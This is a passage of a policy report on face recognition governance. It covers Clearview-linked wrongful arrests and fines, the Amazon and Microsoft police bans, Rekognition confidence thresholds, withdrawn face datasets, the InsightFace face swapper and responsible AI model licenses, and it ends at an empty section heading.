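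Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, was arrested after a Clearview search linked her to thefts from banks in Fargo, North Dakota. In April and May 2025, a woman had used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from the banks. Police in neighboring West Fargo ran the search, which returned a "potential suspect with similar features" to Lipps, and passed the result to the Fargo police. A Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driver's license photo, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). The detective then wrote in court documents that she appeared to match in facial features, body type and hairstyle.

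Nobody from the Fargo police spoke to Lipps before her arrest, PPC Land reports. Officers arrested her in July while she was looking after her grandchildren, and she spent more than five months in custody. She had never been to North Dakota, and her bank records put her more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the crimes. Prosecutors dropped the charges on December 23, and she was released on Christmas Eve, according to The Jerusalem Post. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted his department had made "a few" errors.

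The detective may technically have obeyed Clearview's rule, since the match was not the only basis for the arrest. The detective also looked at other pictures of Lipps, but this only repeated the comparison that the software had already made. The rule also bound only Clearview's customer, West Fargo, while Fargo made the case. Zibolski said his own department "would not have allowed" the technology. Such a rule does little good if the customer can send the result to a department that never accepted the rule.

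Cleveland police investigating the murder of Blake Story also relied on a Clearview match, which they used to obtain a warrant to search Qeyeon Tolbert's home. In January 2025 Judge Richard McMonagle threw out the evidence from that search. He compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which can't justify a search by itself, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. According to the defense side's account in NACDL's *State v. Tolbert*, the detective presented the match as a positive identification and did not tell the judge who signed the warrant that it came from face recognition. Prosecutors appealed and argue that the match was one part of a larger investigation. Tolbert may be guilty, so this is not an established wrongful arrest, but the case shows that a court can exclude evidence when police treat a lead as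 proof, provided that the defense finds out about the face recognition search.

Tom's Hardware describes Lipps as at least the ninth American whom police have wrongly arrested after a face recognition match. Clearview was not the vendor in all of these cases:

- **Quran Reid** sued a Louisiana sheriff and a detective in September 2023. He alleges that the detective relied solely on a match to seek a warrant over a stolen credit card, as Fortune (2023) reports. The sheriff's office was a Clearview customer, according to the New York Times.
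- **Porcha Woodruff** was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking and held her for 10 hours. Detroit's software came from a different company, DataWorks Plus. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025).
- **Robert Dillon**, of Fort Myers, Florida, became a suspect in an attempt to lure a child in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* describes the software only as an "AI-assisted" program. A restaurant employee picked Dillon's photo out of a lineup, which has the same weakness as the detective's comparison in Fargo: the witness was looking at a man whom the software had chosen for his resemblance to the culprit.

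Courts haven't settled what an officer risks by skipping the extra work. Woodruff lost, but in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity to a detective who had arrested an innocent man solely on a match, according to Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026). The ruling lets the man's suit continue and gives police a reason for caution that no vendor's disclaimer provides. Clearview can close the account of a department that misuses results, but there is no public sign that it closed West Fargo's or Cleveland's.

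### European fines and the argument over jurisdiction

European regulators objected to Clearview's database itself, regardless of who searched it. In 2022, Italy, Greece and France each fined the company 20 million euros, and the UK fined it 7.5 million pounds. France fined it another 5.2 million euros in 2023 for ignoring its order, and the Netherlands fined it 30.5 million euros in 2024. Vlačihová puts the total at 107 million euros and describes the fines as unenforced, and no regulator has announced a payment.

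Greece could not deliver its decision to Clearview. The GDPR requires foreign companies it covers to appoint a representative in the EU, but Clearview has never done so. With no office or representative there, it has little that European authorities could seize. In October 2025 noyb, the Austrian group that is also pursuing PimEyes, filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which could put Clearview's managers at personal risk when they travel.

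Clearview has fought the British fine in court, arguing that the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner, had no power over it. The dispute is about a provision that extends British data protection law to a company abroad if its processing relates to monitoring the behavior of people in the UK. According to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, Clearview says that it monitors nobody and that any monitoring is done by its customers. Those customers are foreign police and security agencies, and one country doesn't normally regulate how another carries out policing and security work. Clearview argued that its own processing is so closely tied to that of the agencies that it should fall outside the law too.

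A lower tribunal accepted a version of this argument in October 2023 and ruled for Clearview. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on October 6, 2025. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*, Williams, Church and Butler (2025) held that automated collection, sorting and storage of data can count as monitoring, even with no human watching, if someone may later use the data to profile a person. They also held that the law covers a company whose processing merely relates to monitoring by its customers, and that the exemption for state activities doesn't extend to a private supplier in the way Clearview had argued.

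The ruling sent the case back to the lower tribunal without upholding the fine. That tribunal must still decide whether Clearview broke the law and what it should pay. Clearview won permission to appeal in December 2025 (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025), and the Court of Appeal heard the case from October 19 to 21, 2026. The campaign group Privacy International argued there that only governments can claim the protection owed to governments (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026). No judgment had appeared by early December 2026. Clearview says an order to delete data could end its business, so the deletion order that came with the fine may threaten it more than the fine itself.

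Clearview's restriction on its customers has therefore helped it legally in two places. In Illinois, selling only to government brought it within an exemption from BIPA, and in Britain its defense is based on having government customers. Few developers have such a strong reason to keep a use restriction. But this reason applies only to limiting who the customers are, and Clearview gains no comparable legal protection from making sure that police treat a match only as a lead.

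### Compensation in shares

After the New York Times article, people whose faces were in Clearview's database filed class actions in several US states, and a federal court in Chicago took on eleven of the cases together. The first settlement talks failed because Clearview couldn't make a large payment. The mediator, a retired judge, said it could not pay a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars. The two sides then agreed to an unusual settlement in which the class would take a share of the company.

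The settlement would give the class the value of a 23 percent stake in Clearview if the company was sold or went public. That stake was worth $51.75 million in January 2024, based on an estimated company value of $225 million. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or demand 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. Illinois residents would each get ten shares of the proceeds, people in California, New York and Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one. The settlement placed no new limits on whom Clearview could sell to or what it could collect.

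All eight original class representatives refused to agree to the deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them. A coalition of state attorneys general also opposed it. Two class members, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, objected that it tied victims' compensation to the growth of the business that had harmed them. The advocacy group Public Citizen, which brought their appeal, said the deal required class members to endorse the activity they considered unlawful. This is a serious objection to the deal as a means of control, because every new police contract would raise the value of the victims' stake.

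The trial court approved the settlement in March 2025, but the federal appeals court in Chicago threw out the approval on July 13, 2026, because nobody had negotiated on behalf of the people who would get only one share. The judges did not object to payment in equity or to the lack of limits on Clearview's conduct. They reasoned that Clearview was unlikely to give up its business model in a settlement, and that a trial might have used up the company's money before it paid anyone. The case has gone back to the trial court, where the parties can try to reach a new agreement.

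## Amazon, Microsoft and IBM limits on police face recognition

In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all announced within four days that they would keep their face recognition software away from police. Clearview, a much smaller company, was reserving its face search for police at the time. Amazon and Microsoft sell software without a database of faces, so a police department that uses it supplies its own photographs, usually mug shots.

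### Three announcements in four days

IBM acted first. On June 8, 2020, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software", according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Peters (2020) reported in *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology* that IBM would also stop developing and researching the technology. IBM withdrew the product from all customers, including police, rather than restricting how they could use it. But the phrase "general purpose" does not rule out custom-built systems. And because IBM set no rule for customers, there are no terms of service that would show whether its commitment still holds in 2026.

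Two days later Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, the face recognition service of its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon wrote in its two-paragraph statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, that it hoped the year would give Congress time to pass a law on face recognition. It exempted organizations such as Thorn and the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which use the software to find trafficking victims and missing children. The statement doesn't define "police", and Amazon did not answer when the Associated Press asked whether federal agencies were included, according to Courthouse News. Congress had passed no such law by May 18, 2021, when Amazon extended the pause indefinitely. Amazon gave no explanation for the extension, Computer Weekly notes. The ACLU (2021) welcomed the decision.

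On June 11, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell face recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). He added that it wasn't supplying any at the time, so Microsoft lost no existing police customers by making the promise. Microsoft had already turned down a California agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over, though it had approved a deal with a US prison.

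### The wording in 2026

The May 2026 AWS service terms still include Amazon's pause, but it is narrower than the one announced in 2020. It now covers only the use of Rekognition's face comparison feature "by police departments in connection with criminal investigations". Police may still use the feature to look for missing persons.

The same terms set four rules for "law enforcement agencies" that compare faces in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence independently before the agency acts on a match in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties. The agency must train its staff and tell the public how it uses the software. Except in emergencies, it must also obtain an independent review, such as a warrant, before it keeps a particular person under sustained surveillance. Oddly, these rules cover a use that Amazon has suspended. Some of them may be left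 over from before the pause, since Amazon told shareholders in 2022 that it had consulted police customers and civil society groups early in 2020. The rules would also make sense if Amazon thinks that some law enforcement agencies, such as the FBI, are not police departments.

Microsoft's ban also remained in place in mid-2026. Microsoft forbids any use of its Face service "by or for" a police department in the United States, according to the service's documentation, which means the ban also covers a contractor who runs searches for a department. Federal agencies may again fall outside the ban. In the April 2025 version of its code of conduct for AI services, Microsoft specifies "a state or local police department", which would not include the FBI or Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

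### What a 99 percent threshold does

Before the pause, Amazon had tried to limit errors by advising police on how to set up Rekognition. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score out of 100. Customers can choose a threshold, and the software leaves out photographs that score below it. The score is not the percentage chance that two pictures show the same person, and Amazon warns that even a score of 99 doesn't guarantee a match.

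Amazon changed its advice to police on confidence thresholds under criticism. According to *About-Face*, a timeline by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, a company blog post written with a police customer had used a threshold of 85 percent. In July 2018 the ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos, and it wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon objected that the ACLU had set the threshold too low. A spokesperson said police should use at least 95 percent, but on the same day the company published a post recommending 99 percent. Wood (2018), in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, explained that the default of 80 percent was wrong for public safety work.

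The ACLU's test is a starting point for working out what difference this makes. It involved 535 × 25,000 comparisons, or about 13.4 million, so its 28 false matches amount to roughly two per million. A hypothetical police force with 300,000 mug shots that runs 1,000 searches a year would make 300 million comparisons. In this example, half of the people it searches for are in the database, with one photo each. The rates marked "invented" below don't describe Rekognition's actual performance.

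| | Threshold of 80% | Threshold of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| False matches per million comparisons | 2 (from the ACLU's test) | 0.1 (invented) |
| Chance that a suspect's own photo passes | 95% (invented) | 80% (invented) |
| False matches in a year | 600 | 30 |
| Suspects found, out of 500 | 475 | 400 |
| Suspects missed | 25 | 100 |

In this example, the higher threshold removes 570 false matches and loses 75 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the police do with a match. If they check every lead thoroughly, a false match creates some extra work, whereas losing a correct match may leave a crime unsolved. If they arrest people because of a resemblance, as in the wrongful arrests that followed Clearview searches, false matches matter much more.

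The number of false matches also grows with the size of the database. With 3 million mug shots, the 99 percent threshold would produce 300 false matches a year, so a threshold that works for a county may be too low for a large state. Half of the false matches come from searches for people who aren't in the database.

### A sheriff's office without a threshold

In late 2017, the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon became the first law enforcement agency known to use Rekognition. It had more than 300,000 mug shots and ran over 1,000 searches in 2018. When Gizmodo asked about Amazon's advice on confidence thresholds, a spokesperson for the office replied, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold" (*Defense of Amazon's Face Recognition Tool Undermined*).

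*How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*, a Washington Post report reprinted in the Daily Herald, explains that deputies thought they had done something wrong when a search returned nothing. Chris Adzima, who built the system for the sheriff's office, therefore made it return five faces every time and removed the scores. At 1,000 searches a year, deputies would see 5,000 faces. If each person had one photo in the database, at least 4,000 of those faces would belong to the wrong person, even if the software never made a mistake and every suspect was in the database.

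The office had a reasonable defense. Its policy barred investigators from acting on a search result alone, and one of its slides showed a correct match with a score of 96.03 percent, which a 99 percent threshold would have hidden. But deputies couldn't see the confidence scores, so they had no way to tell a strong candidate from a weak one. They could also search with an artist's sketch. Amazon said this broke no rule, but that it expected reviewers to "pay close attention to the confidence" of such matches.

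By spring 2019 nobody had challenged an arrest in the county on the grounds that the software had picked the wrong person. This is weak reassurance, because deputies did not have to mention a face search in their arrest reports. The office credited the software with dozens of arrests, but a public records request turned up only nine case reports that mentioned it.

Amazon could hardly call this a breach, because it had helped the office design the system, including "the proper use of confidence levels". It told Gizmodo that police who ignored the 99 percent figure were not using Rekognition irresponsibly, and it declined to say whether it tracked customers' thresholds. An Amazon spokesman also defended the office for accepting lower confidence to get more leads. POGO records that soon afterwards the company published guidelines under which police should always use 99 percent for identification.

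The threshold was therefore advice, and Amazon cited it mainly when researchers found errors. Because Rekognition runs on Amazon's servers, the company could have set a mandatory minimum for police accounts and refused any search below it. The four rules in the 2026 terms don't include a threshold and rely instead on a trained person's judgment, which suits the way the sheriff's office worked but is much harder for Amazon to check.

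### The FBI's Project Tyr

In January 2024 the news site FedScoop found that the Justice Department's public list of its AI projects included an FBI project named "Amazon Rekognition – AWS – Project Tyr", which was in the "initiation" phase. The entry didn't mention face recognition, and neither Amazon nor the department would clarify whether the FBI had access to the technology.

Amazon denied that it had relaxed its pause. It argued that Rekognition has many features that don't compare faces, and that nothing in the entry showed the FBI violating the pause. This is a fair point, since customers also use Rekognition to find objects in pictures and video, which the pause doesn't cover.

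But the terms would probably allow the FBI to do more. The pause applies to police departments, and the FBI can argue that it isn't one. It does fit Amazon's definition of a law enforcement agency, which is a government body whose main work is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution. Amazon links to an FBI statement as an example of how such agencies should disclose their use of face recognition. If the FBI used Rekognition to identify suspects, Amazon could say that nobody had broken its rule, although many people who read the 2020 announcement would have assumed that "police use" included the FBI.

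### Microsoft's approval process

Microsoft went beyond a written ban by requiring customers to apply for access. Since June 21, 2022, new customers have needed its approval to use the Face service to identify a person or verify an identity, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022). They also need approval to use a feature that recognizes celebrities. Applicants describe their intended use, and Microsoft decides whether the customer and the use qualify. Microsoft gave existing customers a year to apply or lose access. Customers who only wanted to detect faces did not need approval.

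A customer who sets up the Face service must also confirm that it won't be used by or for a US police department. PimEyes relies on a similar checkbox, but Microsoft knows who its customers are and has reviewed their plans, so a police department would have to hide its identity to get access. An approved company could more easily build the service into a product and sell that to police, and Microsoft might learn of this only from purchasing records or a journalist. Microsoft can choose to cut off customers who break the code. It later cut off services to an Israeli military customer, but no comparable action over US police is publicly known.

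In 2022 Microsoft also withdrew features that guessed a person's emotional state, gender or age from a photograph. As with Google's decision to withhold face search, this left no users of the features to monitor. But customers may be able to get the same result by asking a general AI model that accepts pictures how someone feels. Microsoft's code of conduct now forbids customers to use any of its AI services for this purpose.

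General models created the same problem for the police ban. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service gives businesses access to OpenAI's models, and by 2024 some of these could analyze images. In May 2024 Microsoft added a rule banning use of the service for face recognition "by or for" US police departments, Quartz reported. TechCrunch's *Microsoft bans US police departments from using enterprise AI tool* describes this as a clearer statement of an existing ban. A second new rule bars police anywhere in the world from using the service for real-time face recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras and dashboard cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings. The California agency had asked for a similar use years earlier.

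### Whether police use fell or moved

On June 10, 2020, the day Amazon announced its pause, the Washington County Sheriff's Office ended its face recognition program, citing concerns from the community and from Amazon. It said it could look for another supplier but had decided that ending the program "best matches community values". Amazon's pause seems to have led the office to stop using face recognition rather than switch suppliers, but the office was already under local pressure, and it is only one agency.

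Published figures don't show how much police use ended nationwide and how much moved to other companies. Amazon has never disclosed how many police customers it had for face recognition. In 2018 the only two known were Washington County and the city of Orlando, according to the ACLU's *Emails Show How Amazon Is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement*. Microsoft said it had no police customers for face recognition.

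Other agencies could turn to Clearview or to contractors such as Cognitec, IDEMIA and NEC, which were already selling face recognition to police. In 2016, researchers at Georgetown University found at least 52 state or local agencies that had used systems from federal contractors or surveillance firms. New York's police still use face recognition to search for suspects, under a policy they updated in February 2026 (NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026)). Police use of face recognition therefore continued after the three companies' decisions, but this evidence doesn't show that any particular department replaced Rekognition with a specialist product.

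The pause may have had more effect on agencies that had not yet bought face recognition. Rekognition was unusually cheap. Washington County paid about $700 to upload its first large batch of photographs and then about $7 a month. Agencies in California and Arizona had expressed interest, according to emails the ACLU obtained. Some may have gone without face recognition after June 2020, and others may have paid more for it elsewhere.

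## Face datasets and models released for research only

A police force or company that can't buy face recognition from Microsoft can build its own if it has enough labeled photographs of faces, and Microsoft researchers published about 10 million of these in 2016.

To train a face recognition model, a developer feeds it many photographs of each person and adjusts its weights until photographs of the same person produce similar face templates. The trained model works without the photographs, even on people who were never in the training data, and anyone who has the weights file can copy or sell it. A rule about the photographs therefore controls the model only if it also covers models and somebody can show which photographs the developer used.

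### Two datasets and their terms

Microsoft's dataset, MS-Celeb-1M, contained pictures of nearly 100,000 people, many of them not celebrities in the usual sense, copied from the web without their consent. The researcher Adam Harvey, who traces where face datasets go, found 86 pictures of the journalist Glenn Greenwald and 107 of the cryptologist Bruce Schneier (Harvey (2021), *Microsoft Celeb*). Microsoft also published a list of one million names for which researchers could collect more pictures. A group at a laboratory that the Chinese company SenseTime helped run searched the web for those names and added about 7 million images.

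*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) reports that the MS-Celeb-1M license allowed use only for "non-commercial research" and prohibited passing on the dataset or anything derived from it. Harvey nevertheless found papers that used the dataset from IBM, Hitachi, Huawei and SenseTime, and from China's National University of Defense Technology. It is hard to say which of them broke the license, because a company laboratory that publishes a paper is doing research, even if the company later uses what it learned in a product. Microsoft itself made the distinction between research and commercial use less clear by holding a competition on the dataset in 2017, which OrionStar, a Beijing company, won and then advertised its win. SenseTime had supplied surveillance technology to the authorities in Xinjiang, but Gizmodo Australia noted that it was unclear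 whether MS-Celeb-1M had played any part in profiling there.

DukeMTMC was a set of videos of about 2,000 people, mostly students, walking across Duke University's campus in 2014. Eight cameras recorded more than 14 hours of footage, which researchers published in 2016 to test software that follows people from one camera to the next. A standard Creative Commons license let anyone share and adapt the videos for non-commercial purposes, provided they passed on the same terms.

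That license didn't forbid surveillance research, and government use isn't commercial. *Duke MTMC Dataset* (Harvey, 2021) lists users including the Chinese camera maker Hikvision, a Chinese army university and the US Department of Homeland Security. The US Army Research Laboratory helped pay for the dataset. Much of the use that alarmed critics may therefore have complied with the license.

### The 2019 withdrawals

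The Financial Times reported on these uses in April 2019, drawing on Harvey's research, and both datasets went offline that spring. According to Fortune (2019), Microsoft deleted its dataset quietly. It told the Financial Times that "the research challenge is over". Carlo Tomasi, one of the Duke researchers, apologized in a letter to the student newspaper, writing that he had never worked on face recognition and took full responsibility for his mistakes, according to the Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019). His team had broken the university's research ethics guidelines by filming outdoors and releasing the videos without protections.

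Neither withdrawal came with a request to stop using the data. The creators of Tiny Images, another dataset withdrawn over ethical concerns, asked people to stop using it and delete their copies.

By June 10, 2019, users had downloaded MS-Celeb-1M 44 times from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data. That autumn InsightFace, an open-source face analysis project, and Imperial College London held a new competition and supplied 25 gigabytes of faces cropped from the dataset. In November Microsoft's own researchers posted a paper that used the dataset, and they released a smaller version of it on GitHub.

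### Tracing the copies through 946 papers

Peng and colleagues at Princeton University studied how researchers had used the two datasets, including through copies. For comparison, they added Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a face recognition test set from 2007 that had not been withdrawn.

Peng and colleagues began with the papers that cited each dataset and extracted the passages that mentioned it. They read these passages to find derivatives, such as cleaned or cropped copies, copies labeled by race or gender, and models trained on the pictures. They then collected the papers citing the more popular derivatives, because a researcher who uses a derivative may not cite the original. This produced 1,404 papers for MS-Celeb-1M, 1,393 for DukeMTMC and 7,732 for LFW. Peng read a 20 percent sample for each dataset, capped at 400 papers, and recorded what each paper had used. Removing overlaps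 left 946 papers in the sample.

The team identified 35 derived datasets and 21 GitHub repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. In the sampled papers from 2020, the year after the withdrawals, they found the following uses:

| Source of the data in 2020 papers | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| Derived datasets | 17 | 72 |
| Trained models | 26 | 0 |
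| Total in the sample | 54 | 73 |
| Rough total for all papers collected (sample × 5) | 270 | 365 |

Most researchers could use a derivative instead of the original dataset. DukeMTMC-ReID accounted for 63 of the 73 uses of the Duke videos. It contains cropped images for person re-identification, the task of recognizing the same pedestrian on different cameras, and was still free to download. Researchers most often used MS-Celeb-1M through models trained on it, and half of those 26 uses involved models from InsightFace or its recognition method, ArcFace.

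Some of the 2020 papers may describe work that began before the withdrawals, so the counts don't show how many researchers knowingly ignored the withdrawals. The totals are also too low, because the search missed some derivatives and covered only published research. Peng couldn't always tell which version a paper had used. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan's earlier *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down* found at least 135 papers that used the Duke data after the takedown. It called the removal "only a cosmetic response".

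### How the non-commercial term got lost

Derived datasets seem to have followed the flow-down clause in the Duke license. All four that were still available repeated the non-commercial term, and the team found no clear evidence of commercial use. For MS-Celeb-1M, four of the seven derived datasets repeated the term, but only 3 of the 21 model repositories did.

Of the other 18 repositories, nine had licenses that allow commercial use and nine had no license. Publishing a file without a license doesn't normally give others permission to sell it, so Peng and colleagues overstate the case when they describe all 18 as commercially licensed. But a developer who downloaded one of these models would have seen no warning against commercial use. Microsoft's license had disappeared along with the dataset's website, and it was unclear whether the license had ever covered trained models.

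The team also read 14 online discussions in which developers asked whether they could sell products built on such models. One participant wrote that nearly everyone assumes data licenses don't apply to models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Another pointed out that it is hard to prove what data went into a finished product. A company that trained a commercial model on restricted photographs would fairly clearly break the license, but it can get almost the same result by downloading a model someone else trained. Peng and colleagues call their evidence on commercial use tentative and anecdotal. They recommend that dataset creators state whether a restriction extends to models, and that conferences check whether authors have used withdrawn data.

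### Use after 2020

Later evidence is less complete. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that a GitHub search for the names of withdrawn datasets, including MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, found no machine learning systems using them. A search by name is a weak test, since it misses any model whose description doesn't mention its training data. Peng and colleagues had found 20 repositories with MS-Celeb-1M models still online after the withdrawal.

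The Duke data is easier to trace because researchers report their test scores separately for each dataset. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) names DukeMTMC as one of the two most widely used datasets in the work it covers, and notes that Duke had retracted it. *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning via Reinforced Knowledge Distillation for Occluded Person Re-Identification* (July 2025) still reported results on three versions of the data. The researchers promised to withhold their data-processing code and trained models for ethical and legal reasons, so they seem to have known there was a problem. The more likely reason for using the data is that a new method has to be compared with older ones on the same pictures, since publication delays can't explain tests reported six years after the withdrawal.

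### InsightFace and its face swapper

InsightFace releases its code under the MIT license, which permits commercial use, but limits its trained models to "non-commercial academic research", according to InsightFace's *Enterprise Face & Person AI*. The code can't recognize anyone without a model, so the model terms are the ones that limit its use. InsightFace also distributes a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M and states that models trained on it are for non-commercial research only, according to *UniFace model weights*. This condition closes the gap that Microsoft left, but it is odd because Microsoft's license did not allow anyone to redistribute the photographs.

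The project's best-known model is a face swapper called inswapper_128, which puts one person's face on another person's body in a picture or video. InsightFace's recognition model computes a face template from a single photograph of the first person. The swapper combines that template with a 128-by-128-pixel crop of the second person's face, and generates a face with the first person's features and the second person's expression, pose and lighting. The software then pastes the result back into the frame. Unlike a deepfake model, the swapper needs no training for each new person.

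InsightFace originally offered the file as a download from Google Drive. Other developers soon built it into free tools that require little skill. Roop offered face swaps with one click, ReActor grew out of Roop, and FaceFusion added more features, according to InsightFace's *The Evolution of Neural Network Face Swapping* (2025). Users could also combine these tools with Stable Diffusion. In the same article, InsightFace acknowledges the risk of non-consensual pornography. Swapping faces for fun or to humiliate a classmate isn't academic research, so much of the ordinary use of these tools probably falls outside the license, though nobody has counted it.

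InsightFace has made some effort to control copies of the swapper. Hugging Face disabled one copy at the original author's request and replaced it with a notice, *Access to this model has been disabled*. Other copies remained. In *innswap / README.md*, an uploader named Dullson describes the model as available for non-commercial research but tags it with the MIT license, so a developer who checks only the tag would think it was free to sell. FaceFusion distributes the weights itself and labels them non-commercial, according to *FaceFusion Mobile model sets*. No lawsuit by InsightFace over the swapper has come to light.

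Businesses have taken the license more seriously. RunDiffusion, a company that rents out image-generation software online, stopped installing the swapper for its customers because its license restricts commercial use. Customers can still upload the file to their RunDiffusion storage, and the company tells them to buy a license if their project is commercial. In *Commercial authorization request for IP-Adapter-FaceID with licensed InsightFace models*, the developer of an unreleased image generator says it is asking InsightFace for a license because a component it wants to use depends on InsightFace's models.

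InsightFace sells such licenses for both its recognition models and the swapper. It says it reviews the intended use before licensing a face-swapping model and won't authorize anything harmful or illegal. The review could stop a disreputable app company that applies, but someone who already has the file has no reason to apply. The non-commercial term is also poorly suited to preventing sexual deepfakes, since many people who make them aren't selling anything. The term does protect InsightFace's income. The company now advertises the swapper as "the de facto standard for open-source face swapping", a status it owes partly to free tools whose users mostly aren't researchers.

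InsightFace directs users who want better quality to its own product, Picsi.Ai. Dullson complains that the newer, higher-resolution face swapper is available only through a bot on the chat service Discord. InsightFace can refuse requests made through the bot.

### Signs that withdrawal had some effect

Withdrawal did make the original datasets harder to get. Peng and colleagues could not find the original Duke videos anywhere, and they found five Reddit posts from people looking for copies of DukeMTMC (three posts) or MS-Celeb-1M (two). Of the 14 uses of the original Duke dataset in their sample, only one was in a 2020 paper. This drop is weak evidence that withdrawal reduced use, because most researchers had already preferred the cropped version. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) lists MS-Celeb-1M and two other prominent face datasets as no longer available from their original sources.

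Some researchers also changed their habits. The *Instruct-ReID* (2023) team checked that none of the datasets in its collection of person re-identification tests had been withdrawn. It published links instead of copies, so that users would still need the original owners' approval. No one has counted how many teams do this, and the Duke results from 2025 show that others don't.

Other researchers have tried to replace scraped photographs with computer-generated faces. *VariFace* (2024) acknowledges that the best methods, including its own, still train the generator on real photographs. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) found faces from the generators' training photographs in six leading synthetic datasets, so people who never agreed to be in the original collection can also appear in its replacement.

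## Responsible AI licenses and the Llama license

Microsoft's license for its face dataset didn't make clear whether its rules covered models trained on the data, and most people who shared such models dropped the non-commercial term. Responsible AI licenses try to address both problems by explicitly covering a model and whatever others make from it, and by including flow-down clauses meant to keep the restrictions in place when people share either.

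Two licenses from 2022 set the pattern for later ones. BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, wrote one for BLOOM, its multilingual language model. Three months later, the original Stable Diffusion came out under a very similar license, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022). RAIL stands for Responsible AI License, and M for model. "Open" means that the license lets people use, change and redistribute the model, including for profit, except for the uses it prohibits.

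### The clauses

Both licenses give the user a free, worldwide and perpetual right to copy, modify and distribute the model. Both describe this right as irrevocable but make it subject to their other terms.

BLOOM's license forbids 13 uses and Stable Diffusion's forbids 11. The first item on both lists is any use that breaks the law, and some of the rest, such as exploiting minors, are illegal almost everywhere. Others are often lawful, such as giving medical advice or predicting for the police who will commit a crime. BLOOM's drafters explain in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* that they chose uses for which the model was technically unreliable or which raised ethical and legal concerns. The Stable Diffusion license omits BLOOM's bans on impersonating people and on publishing text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. Neither license mentions military use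 or sexual images, though the ban on harassment would cover a sexual deepfake of a classmate.

The flow-down clause requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own terms, tell recipients about the restrictions and give them a copy of the license. Both licenses define distribution to include running the model as an online service, and derivatives to include a new model trained to imitate the old one's output.

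**Termination.** Neither license says that a user who breaks the rules loses the right to use the model. Only a patent lawsuit by the user ends any rights. Both licenses reserve a right to restrict forbidden use "remotely or otherwise", but no one can remotely restrict the use of a weights file on a private computer. Later licenses are stricter. BigCode, the project behind the code-writing model StarCoder, made compliance "a condition to the grants".

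The flow-down clause is unclear about enforcement. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licenses, examined a general version of the BLOOM license that other developers can adopt. He points out that the clause requires developers to make the restrictions enforceable, but doesn't clearly require them to enforce anything. Suppose a company improves BigScience's model and one of its users harasses somebody with it. Mitchell couldn't tell from the license whether the victim could sue the user, whether BigScience could, or whether the company had to. He thinks a stronger license would settle these points and require developers to report suspected violations to the developer they got the model from.

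### From BLOOM to a medical app

BLOOM's ban on medical advice can get lost in several places on its way to the public. The people in this table are invented.

| What someone does | What the license requires | How the ban drops out |
|---|---|---|
| A developer fine-tunes BLOOM on medical questions and uploads the result | Put the restrictions in her own license and pass on BLOOM's | She leaves the license field empty or picks a permissive license such as MIT |
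| A company offers her model as an online symptom checker | Bind its customers to the restrictions | The company reads only the label on her model |
| A programmer publishes code that downloads her model to the user's computer | Unclear, because he shares code and not the model | He puts an MIT license on his code and doesn't mention the model's |
| A competitor trains a new model on BLOOM's answers | Treat the new model as a derivative | Nothing in the new model's files shows where the answers came from |

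The developer in the first row breaks the license, knowingly or through carelessness, but everyone after her may act in good faith. The company might have dropped the symptom checker if it had seen the ban. Even if the text had been kept intact, though, the company could have read the ban and ignored it.

Some companies do try to keep the license text intact. The *BigScience RAIL Guide* from SK Telecom, a Korean phone company, tells staff that any model they derive from BLOOM must carry the same restrictions.

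### How many models carry such licenses

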